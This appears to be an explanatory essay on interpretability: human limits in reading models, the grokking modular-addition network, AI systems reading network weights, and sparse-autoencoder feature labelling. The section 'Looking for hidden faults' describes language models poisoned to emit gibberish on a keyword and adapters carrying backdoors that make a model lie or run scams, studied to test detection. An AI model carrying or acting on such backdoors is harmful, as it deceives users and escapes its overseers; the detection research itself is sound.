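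Slack and colleagues also counted the operations in each calculation. Following a path of five questions through a decision tree took 17 operations, and a path of ten took 32. At that rate, the 20 questions in Lipton's tree would take about 62. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggests that people struggle above about 100 operations. But none of the trees or regressions were that large, so the cause could be something else about networks. If the limit is roughly right, a single unit in a large language model, with its thousands of inputs, is far beyond it.

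Shorter models are not always easier to understand. Lage and colleagues cite work by Allahyari and Lavesson and by Elomaa in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable, though Allahyari and Lavesson measured how understandable people judged a model to be, not how well they could predict it. A very short model may puzzle readers because it leaves out things they expect to matter. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants found the two-attribute model too simplistic because it ignored six other facts they could see about each apartment. A study by Kulesza and others, also cited by Lage and colleagues, found that people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of a recommendation system.

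### Whether experts would do better

Nearly all of these participants were lay people who spent less than an hour on the task. More recent studies with human readers have not filled this gap. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) asked people from an online panel to evaluate solutions to combinatorial problems. An exploratory round with 73 participants found a significant link between a solution's complexity and people's preferences about interpretability. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) recruited 24 experts who work on AI and studied how the format of a feature's description affects how readers interpret it. However, it covered only 12 features and aimed for qualitative insight rather than measuring how reliably the experts understood them.

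Experts would surely do better than these lay participants on some of the tasks. Someone who works with regressions every day would not find a negative coefficient strange, and would know to check a model on unusual cases. But experts are unlikely to have a much larger working memory, and the people who failed with five interacting variables in Halford and colleagues' study were academics. Expertise helps mainly by providing better chunks and tools, and the experiments allowed little use of either.

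The results are therefore much stronger evidence about unaided reading than about what experts can achieve when they use a computer to search for patterns in the weights. If people struggle to trace a network with a few dozen parameters by hand, experts will not trace one with a trillion that way.

### A network that adds by rotating

In the best-known example of such work, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which is like adding on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The dimensions they list imply about 227,000 weights, which a person could read in 16 hours. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so a table of all the answers would be far shorter than the network. But the network was trained on only 30% of the sums and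 eventually got nearly all of the others right, so it must contain something more general than a table of the training answers.

What it contains is a procedure based on angles. A clock face with 12 hours is enough to illustrate it, using the sum 9 + 5 = 2:

1. Turn each number into a direction. With 30 degrees to the hour, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees.
2. Combine the two directions to get the direction of the sum. Here 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees.
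3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and that direction. The number 2 is at 60 degrees, so the angle is zero and the score is 1. The number 3 is 30 degrees away and scores 0.87.
4. Repeat the process with a different angle per hour and add up the scores. With 150 degrees to the hour, 2 scores 1 again but 3 scores −0.87. The totals are 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour, and no wrong answer gets more than 1.

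The last step matters more with 113 numbers, because with a single angle the best wrong answer would score 0.998. The network uses five different angles, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. It represents each direction by its sine and cosine, and it combines two directions with identities from school trigonometry. If *w* is the angle per unit, then for the inputs *a* and *b*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

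A similar identity gives the sine.

The researchers found this by looking for wave patterns rather than by reading the weights in order. An early clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. The researchers then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The weights that encode the input numbers made substantial use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those six.

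Nanda and colleagues altered the network to check whether the regular waves were a side effect of some other mechanism, and measured the change in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. When they replaced 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with simple formulas for one frequency each, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been acting as noise.

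This is strong evidence that the description is faithful, and the researchers could test all 12,769 possible inputs. The description is still an approximation. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and 79 units did not fit the simple formulas well.

The description also helped to explain how the network had learned. The network's accuracy on sums outside the training set stayed low for a long time, then rose sharply after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a phenomenon called grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five key frequencies and found that the procedure had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. But they took those frequencies from the finished network, and they could not have predicted when accuracy would rise.

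Nanda and colleagues write that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would require automated methods. The task was also unusually favourable, because it has an exact mathematical definition and one mechanism solves all of it. Kimi K3 has about 12 million times as many weights as the addition network, nobody can list its possible inputs, and it presumably contains very many mechanisms. Size is not the only obstacle, because the 432-parameter network that ARC has still not explained is about 500 times smaller than the addition network. The addition network was easier because its weights followed a pattern that mathematicians already had a tool for.

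### What later work corrected

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to related tasks, said there was strong evidence that the network runs a completely understandable algorithm. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) agreed that such networks use waves, but said that fully understanding how a transformer does modular addition was still a challenge, especially in theory. The identity above multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, but the middle layer of the network can only compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products appear in that layer's output, but not how the layer approximates them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* later filled this gap.

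The original account also does not cover every network that learns modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can produce a network that adds by a qualitatively different mechanism. Simpler networks without attention used every available frequency, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. The paper proposes a single abstract algorithm that would cover these cases. Some of the original description also applies to very different models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), researchers trained an image generator to do modular addition with pictures of numbers and found that it too combines waves using trigonometric identities.

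*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied the standard Fourier transform to networks that had learned modular multiplication. It found that they used all frequencies about equally, and it did not attempt a full explanation. Multiplication seemed to involve a different and less readable algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this was an artefact of the transform, which lists the numbers in the order that suits addition.

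Multiplication has a different natural order. When counting starts again from 0 at 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which cover every number from 1 to 6. To multiply 2 by 6, the second and third powers, we add 2 and 3 and look up the fifth power, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 12 − 7 = 5. Multiplying numbers therefore amounts to modular addition of their positions in the list. When the researchers used a version of the transform that follows this order, they needed only a few frequencies to describe the input weights, and the units fell into clear groups, much as in the addition network.

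For more than two years, then, a network appeared to have no short description when it did have one. Researchers could correct the mistake because they could work out which order to try from the mathematics of multiplication. No comparable theory exists for most of what a large language model does, such as recognising sarcasm or summarising a contract.

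## Handing the weights to an AI system to read

Nanda and colleagues could explain the addition network because they recognised its waves from mathematics they already knew. Large language models train on more mathematics and code than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they process text far faster than people do. Several researchers have therefore given a network's weights to a language model and asked it what the network does.

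The largest models have too many weights for an AI system to read in practice, however fast it is. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) found that each printed weight takes 2.6 to 4.6 tokens, depending on the format. Even at 2.6 tokens per weight, Kimi K3's weights would come to more than seven trillion tokens, far more than any current model can take in at once. Showing them all to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $29 million at the $4 per million tokens that Kundu paid. The experiments have used much smaller networks.

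The idea attracted wide attention on 2 November 2026, when Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues published a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the networks in the post were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Takehi and colleagues printed each network's weights as text, with one line for each input, and asked Astra in ordinary language what the network had learned to do. Four of the networks played the simple video games Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. In the prompt, the researchers explained which inputs stood for the player's piece, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, but did not list any games to choose from. Astra named all four games without tools.

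### Reading the layout of a game

The day after the post appeared, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London began a three-day attempt to repeat the work. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, three for each network. Both models did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, so the models were getting their answers from how the weights were arranged.

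Most of that information is in the first layer, which holds about 16,000 of each network's roughly 17,000 weights. Each network receives the game as a 10 × 10 grid, with a separate copy of the grid for each kind of object, so every first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. Training changes a first-layer weight by an amount proportional to its input. If the ball never enters a certain square, the input for "ball in this square" is always zero, and its weights stay at their small starting values. Squares where objects often appear end up with larger weights. The first layer therefore becomes a rough map of where objects appeared during training.

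People can read this map too. If we colour each square by the size of its weights, Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom and Pac-Man's maze as a set of corridors, and both disappear if we shuffle the weights.

To find out whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games, one a familiar game that the original tests had not used and two of their own design. They asked Astra about each network three times:

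| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player walks to a mole and hits it with the "do nothing" action | The nine holes, the danger in some of them, and the game's name | That "do nothing" hits the mole |
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it | The moving goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | That the spaceship fires the hazards |
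| A shooter stays on the middle row and fires with "up" and "down" | The layout in all three runs, and the shooting in one | The shooting in two runs, and in all three that missed shots wrap around the screen |

Astra recovered the layout every time. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with much less training, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it mostly missed the rules, and called the asteroid game Frogger in all three runs. Goworek and colleagues point out that an audit would need to catch the kind of behaviour Astra missed. A person who knows where the moles appear but not how to hit one could not predict the network's moves.

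### Where the names come from

In the game tests, the prompt told the reader what each input meant. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed most of that help. Ahmed trained networks of about 125,000 parameters to classify small images, then gave Claude Opus 5.5 all their weights but no tools or class names.

Claude's arithmetic was good. For example, it correctly inferred that a network had gone through about three training updates. It did this using one type of layer, which keeps a running record of how much its activations vary. The record starts at 1, and each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of a new measurement. If the new measurements are small, the record is about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 after three updates, and Claude made its inference from values like this.

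Claude also named CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs in ten classes, when given the weights of a network trained on it. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 of such a network stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude found this division in the pattern of positive and negative weights in the last layer.

Ahmed then reordered the outputs, moving the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, which left the network's accuracy unchanged. Claude found the division at the new positions, but still named the classes as if they were in the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong, and it took the outputs for automobiles and trucks to be those for deer and horses. A reader who had followed the calculation from the pixels to the outputs would not have needed to know the order of the outputs.

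The same habit appeared with less familiar images:

| What the network had learned to classify | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard order | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, outputs reordered | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, weights then shuffled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Japanese characters | MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | 80% and 85% |
| Fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45%, 50% and 60% |
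| Satellite images | Animal photographs from CIFAR-10 | 70% |

Claude correctly noticed that a feature for dark green in the satellite network favoured output 4, but it concluded that output 4 stood for frogs, when it stood for trees. The network was right on 99.57% of its test images, so poor training can't explain the mistake.

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and notes that tracing 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader. Claude wrote that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. A language model may do better with special training and help from ordinary code. Ahmed cites Weight Oracles, a system whose developers report up to 99% accuracy in simulating small transformers from their weights.

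Kundu found a similar mixture with Claude Opus 5.5 on other networks. Four of them played Atari games by reading the console's memory, whose layout doesn't form a picture. Claude named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time on Pong and Freeway and never on Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it found the memory locations with unusually large weights and recognised them from published lists of what each location stores, but it remembered no list that fitted Ms. Pac-Man.

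The clearest contrast comes from Kundu's tests on small language models, in which Claude could use code to analyse the weights but not to run the model. One model had learned from Python programs, one from Japanese in Latin letters and one from English. When asked what the model had learned from, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. In the same runs, it had to find copying heads, parts of the attention mechanism that continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" came earlier and "A" has just appeared again, these heads favour "B". Each model had 24 heads, one of which copied strongly when Kundu ran the full model. Claude named that head every time, although on two of the models it usually named others as well.

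Astra found the copying heads by multiplying weight matrices to see what each head attends to and what it passes on, a method human researchers had published years before. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that such abilities probably come from training on earlier experiments by people. Goworek and colleagues cite a similar comment by Nanda on the original blog post, that Astra was surprisingly good at old-fashioned interpretability research and nothing spooky was going on. If so, we should expect these systems to do well where a known method applies, as with the copying heads, and to guess where none does.

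### A network that can be turned back into a program

Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra only the rules and source code of a game and asked it to write the weights of a new network. One such network, for Breakout, scored 517 points. When the Turing researchers repeated this three times, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307.

These networks look very different from trained ones. The Breakout network in the original post has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, so a small change in the input can switch a unit fully on or off. Such a unit can be translated into an "if" statement in an ordinary program.

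Goworek and colleagues tested whether AI systems could make that translation for the whole network. They separately gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra the weights of a Breakout network by Astra, along with the game's rules and source code. Each had to write a Python program that would choose the same moves as the network. They could analyse the weights with code, but could not run the network or simulate the game. Claude took about six minutes and Astra about four.

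Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. The programs also give the same account of how the network works. Two units detect the ball's direction, and four others compute where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then steers the paddle to that spot. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. These three sentences describe the network completely, and a person who reads them can predict its play.

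The two AI systems seem to have relied on the weights, although a competent programmer might write the same program from the rules of Breakout alone. They also translated Breakout networks that played badly, including one that scored a single point, and their programs reproduced the bad moves exactly. They produced matching programs for Astra's network even when the researchers told them nothing about the game.

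This result is far better than any reading of a trained network described so far, because of how the network was made. Astra had apparently worked out a short strategy and then expressed it as weights, so a short description existed before the network did. ARC has not managed to explain the 432-parameter network, which is about 47 times smaller but was produced by training.

The same approach works poorly when no short program can do the task. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its networks got 50% right on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%, and training a network of the same size gets 97%. We would expect this from Lillicrap and Kording's argument.

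Networks written this way could still help interpretability, as Goworek and colleagues suggest, because researchers know what every unit does and can check a new method against the right answer. It is uncertain whether a method that works on these networks would also work on trained ones.

### Looking for hidden faults

A natural use for weight reading is to inspect a model for dangerous behaviour without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this on language models with 190 million parameters. They poisoned some of the models with training examples that made them write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave Astra the weights of one clean and one poisoned model, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could open the files but not run any code.

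They also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. The malicious ones made the model lie constantly or run a scam, and the harmless ones made it talk as if to a child or sound depressed. In the hardest test, the malicious adapter had a backdoor, meaning it changed the model's behaviour only when a keyword appeared.

| What Astra had to pick out of a pair | Correct answers | Chance of doing as well or better by guessing |
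|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, at two levels of reasoning effort | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | 89% and 43% |

The results in the first and third rows are unlikely to be luck, but Goworek and colleagues accept that 7 out of 10 is not good evidence. Even the low percentages need some caution, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent tests. The 23 correct answers came from only four adapters, so one accidental difference between the adapters could explain many of those answers.

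Astra did not identify a trigger or describe the harmful behaviour in any run. Each time it succeeded with the model poisoned throughout training, it relied on the same clue. A few tokens that hardly ever occur in ordinary text still had their starting weights in the clean model, but training had changed them in the poisoned one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they more likely came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned at the end, Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that somebody had trained it to stop writing early.

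Astra had a clean model for comparison and knew that something was wrong with the other one, advantages that a real auditor would often lack. But it had no software for calculation. Kundu let Claude Opus 5.5 analyse weights with code and asked it which of two language models had learned to flatter its users. Claude was right in all six runs, whereas Astra failed in all four attempts that Takehi and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models, so the code may not be the reason Claude did better.

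### How to judge a reading

Since a reader model can give a correct answer for the wrong reason, the answer alone says little about whether it understood the weights. The experiments suggest several checks:

1. Give the reader shuffled or untrained weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly released model, gave the right game or shape for 11 of 28 intact networks in the Turing study. But it did about as well on shuffled ones, and answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed a version of this check, correctly calling all ten of Kundu's untrained networks untrained.
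2. Change whatever the reader could recognise without reading the weights. Ahmed did this with the order of the outputs. The number of inputs and outputs can also give a task away. Kundu added dummy inputs and outputs to four networks that had learned simple control tasks, so that they would all have the same shape. By accident, it was the shape of a well-known task called LunarLander, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts.
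3. Use tasks that the reader is unlikely to know. The three additional games separated knowledge of the layout from knowledge of the rules, which the four famous games could not do.
4. Turn the reading into predictions and compare them with what the network does. The decompiled programs passed this check on thousands of game states. Ahmed proposes a stricter test for trained networks, in which the reader gets one specific input and has to calculate the exact output from the weights, but has not yet run it.
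5. Decide how to grade the answers before seeing them, and repeat each test. Even then, rules can misfire. Claude described handwritten digits when it read the weights of a network that drew circles, and one such answer counted as correct because it mentioned a "ring".

Kundu's second attempt at the control tasks, with a different number of dummy inputs, gives an idea of what a real reading of the weights looks like. Claude was right in all seven runs in which it mentioned that some inputs might be unused, and wrong in all 21 others. In one successful run it reasoned that training leaves the weights of an unused input untouched, which is also what makes the game maps readable. It then counted six inputs in use and identified the task from that.

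As evidence of understanding, a successful change to the weights has a similar weakness to a description. One of Kundu's networks had never completed its task, and Claude repaired it so that it succeeded every time. The repaired network implements a textbook solution. The repair therefore shows that Claude knew how to do the task, but it is weaker evidence that Claude understood what the network had been doing before.

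Fixing a fault in a model doesn't establish that the explanation behind the fix is right, because quite different changes can fix the same fault. For example, the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern inside two layers and removed that pattern, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude fixed the repetition by changing only the output stage, which raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%.

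*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is a set of 42 tasks that includes several of these precautions. Ten of the tasks ask an AI system to read weights without running the network, for example to work out what a language model learned from some extra training. The system may use code to analyse the weights, while monitoring software checks for attempts to run the network. Before each test, the benchmark rearranges the weights without changing the network's behaviour, so remembering their positions doesn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 on the reading tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928. These are high scores, but rearranging the weights does not stop a system from guessing a familiar task from the network's shape.

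In five other tasks, the AI system must judge whether a requested repair is possible. A fault may be blocking an ability that a language model has, or the model may never have learned the ability, in which case a small edit cannot supply it. The three Claude models that Marasini and colleagues tested scored about 0.5, close to random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. So these systems could answer many set questions about a network's weights but could not reliably tell what the network could do. Each score comes from only one or two attempts per task.

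### What such readers could already be used for

All four studies are preprints that appeared soon after the blog post, and much of their evidence comes from between one and five runs of each test. Goworek and colleagues say that Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of the code for their study, and that nobody has independently reviewed it. The models therefore helped to build their own test. Size is another limit. Reading the language models in the poisoning test in full would take hundreds of millions of tokens, and Kimi K3 has about 15,000 times as many parameters. A reader model has to choose where to look, and in a large network it will miss most of what is there.

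Goworek and colleagues nevertheless argue that AI systems can be useful without being better than people at reading weights, because much of interpretability is repetitive inspection that people have no time for. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, find millions of features in a large model that each need a label. This argument is strongest for work that is easy to check, such as finding copying heads, where running the model soon confirms or refutes the answer. It is weaker when the answer is a name that merely sounds right. Claude, for example, was 70% confident that a network for satellite images had learned to recognise animals.

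## Summarising each part in words

Labelling features is the kind of repetitive inspection that Goworek and colleagues want AI systems to take over, and language models have been doing it since 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the units of GPT-2, a much smaller language model. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a unit was active, and it wrote a short explanation of what activated the unit. They then gave it only the explanation and a text, and it predicted how active the unit would be at each token. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

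According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 units, and over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better labels than GPT-4, but single units are also hard to label because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders, whose labels score significantly higher.

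### How labelling works now

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source system that many later studies follow. It works like this:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text, in this case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it is active. Mark the tokens that activate it and note how strongly they do so.
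3. Show the excerpts to a language model, which writes a short description of what they have in common. This is the feature label.
4. Give the label to a language model along with other excerpts, some of which activate the feature, and ask which ones do. Paulo and colleagues call this test detection. In a second test, called fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are already marked, and the model has to say whether the marks are in the right places.
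5. Compare the answers with the feature's actual activations.

One label from this process, "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A worse one, which began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56.

An example from a 2024 blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the system, shows what such a score measures. A feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If a test has 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that do not (the numbers are invented), 25 of the second group might contain "stop" in some other setting, such as "bus stop". A model that correctly applies the label "the word 'stop'" will then pick 125 excerpts, 100 of which activate the feature. The label's precision, the share of picked excerpts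 that activate the feature, is 100/125 = 80%. Its recall, the share of activating excerpts that the model picked, is 100/100 = 100%.

| Label | Excerpts picked | Precision | Recall | Accuracy over all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 125 | 80% | 100% | 87.5% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Paulo and colleagues' experiments on real features, the median label had an accuracy of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random. So with a typical label, the testing model misjudged about one excerpt in four. A better labelling model may not help much, since labels by the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and labels written by a person scored about the same.

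The method is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Writing labels for a million features would cost about $200 at 2024 prices. Testing 100,000 labels by detection would cost about $590, compared with at least $3,600 for the older method of predicting the activation at every token. Later studies have kept the basic procedure and added safeguards. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, two language models from different companies each write labels and test only the other's.

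### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

The obvious way to label a feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, can miss other words that activate it. Paulo and colleagues labelled one feature this way and got a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect other things. When they used examples from the whole range of activations, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. This broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the first label.

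Researchers can see this failure by scoring a label separately at each level of activation. Labels based on the strongest examples did well on the strongest activations, but their accuracy fell quickly as the activations got weaker. Researchers who test such labels only on the strongest examples will miss this drop.

A name that fits a feature's strongest activations may not fit most of its activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing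 to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, so the name gives a false sense of security. Each mismatch matters less when the feature is weakly active, because it then adds less to the model's calculation, but there are many more weak activations than strong ones.

Drawing examples from the whole range of activation strengths is now common, but it can make labels too vague. One of Paulo and colleagues' features was active on descriptions of food, often leftovers, and the label from its strongest examples scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. The label from the whole range was a vague sentence about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. The weaker examples apparently kept the labelling model from finding the pattern.

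### Features that miss similar texts

A label such as "watermelons" can fit every text that activates a feature and still mislead, because readers will expect the feature to activate whenever a text mentions watermelons, and it may not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

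Most of the features tested in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B did well. But of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard labelling test, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Flaws in the new texts did not cause these failures. In blind comparisons with the original excerpts, people rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

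The 82 features are only 6% of the high scorers, but the true proportion could well be higher. Tian and colleagues tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they had sampled, because they left out those that were rarely active or needed a long stretch of context. They say this may favour simple features. They also found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get larger, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to describe a model in finer detail by using more features.

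A feature can be inactive on some inputs that seem to fit its summary because another feature covers them. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each feature looks sensible alone, and a researcher noticed the gap only by comparing the two. This gap is harmless, but if a feature labelled "harmful requests" had a similar one, an auditor who relied on it to detect such requests would miss every request that fell into the gap.

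### What a feature does to the output

The labels discussed so far describe the texts that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output, which can be quite different. EleutherAI's post describes a feature that was active on punctuation and common words with no obvious connection. The labelling model could not explain it until the researchers also gave it a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely, which included "her", "she" and "herself". The feature promotes female pronouns, which would be very hard to discover from the texts that activate it.

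Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use a feature's weights to describe it. One set of weights determines when the feature is active, and another determines what it adds to the model's activations. Multiplying the second set by the weights of the model's output stage gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest scores, which for a feature about cold include "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". They count a feature as having a clear meaning of this kind if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in how the model represents them, and if a few tokens dominate the scores.

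Only about 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the larger Gemma 2 9B passed, averaged over the layers. These percentages depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, so they don't measure how many features have a meaning. The features that passed had the predicted effect. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a feature that passed changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature that failed. Some of the other features may have effects that no list of words would capture, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to.

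A label based on activations is a poor guide for altering a model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated the GPT-4 labels from Bills and colleagues' study as causal claims. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the units had little or no causal influence on the concepts named in their labels.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found a similar gap for features that researchers select because their activity correlates with a behaviour. When Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language commonly spoken in Turkey, it gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that a selection method ranked first for this task barely changed the probability, but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. In general, predictions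 based on how features and outputs vary together got the direction of the change right in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in an activation, were right in 91% to 97%. The information needed to predict a feature's effect therefore comes from the model's calculations, not from the texts that activate the feature.

### Vague labels that score well

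In the example with "stop", the vaguest label got a precision of 80% because a quarter of the inactive excerpts contained the word. Real tests usually draw the inactive excerpts at random, so almost none would contain it. The vague label would then score close to 100%, while the label that mentions only "don't" would stay at 80%. Yet the vague label could be nearly useless in practice. If "stop" occurs in 10 in every 10,000 excerpts and only one of those 10 activates the feature, someone who relies on the label will be wrong about nine of the 10 excerpts that contain the word.

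Several features can also end up with the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features in two models. In their notes on some of these features, the researchers recorded differences, such as one feature being active in algebra or another predicting "are" and "were", but the label omits them.

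McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.5 bits, and a label supplies 6.65 on average. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader who knows the label choosing between about 2^2.85 = 7 features. The usual tests miss this because they check only whether a label fits its own feature, not whether it fits others equally well. McCann looked only at labels written by people, three words long on average, and many of the features came from the same area of grammar, so the figure for a whole autoencoder could be quite different. He expects automatic labels to be worse but has not tested this.

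A harder test would fix this by adding excerpts on which the labelled feature is inactive but a similar one is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses such a test, and McCann proposes something close to it. It would probably lower many published scores. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels did not distinguish similar features. McCann also gives a more basic reason for caution, citing a study by Heap and others in which features from a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, got similar labelling scores to features from a trained one.

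If the scores are unreliable, people could check the labels themselves. Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers use a system designed for this on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They found that 45% to 51% of the features had good labels. But each researcher personally categorised only about 100 features or fewer, and a program extended their judgements to the rest. The program did this badly. Its verdicts scored 0.23 to 0.29 for agreement with a more careful set of judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the researchers' own verdicts. The study also found that a rule using only the automatic scores approved the labels of 58% of the features that, in the careful judgements, followed no coherent pattern. One of the study's authors made those judgements with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so they are not an independent standard either.

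### How long it would take to read perfect labels

Even if all these problems were solved and every label were perfect, the labels could take years to read. The largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained had 33,554,432 features (usually rounded to 34 million). According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, so ten words each is a fair guess. At 238 words a minute, reading them all would take about 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 working years of 2,000 hours each.

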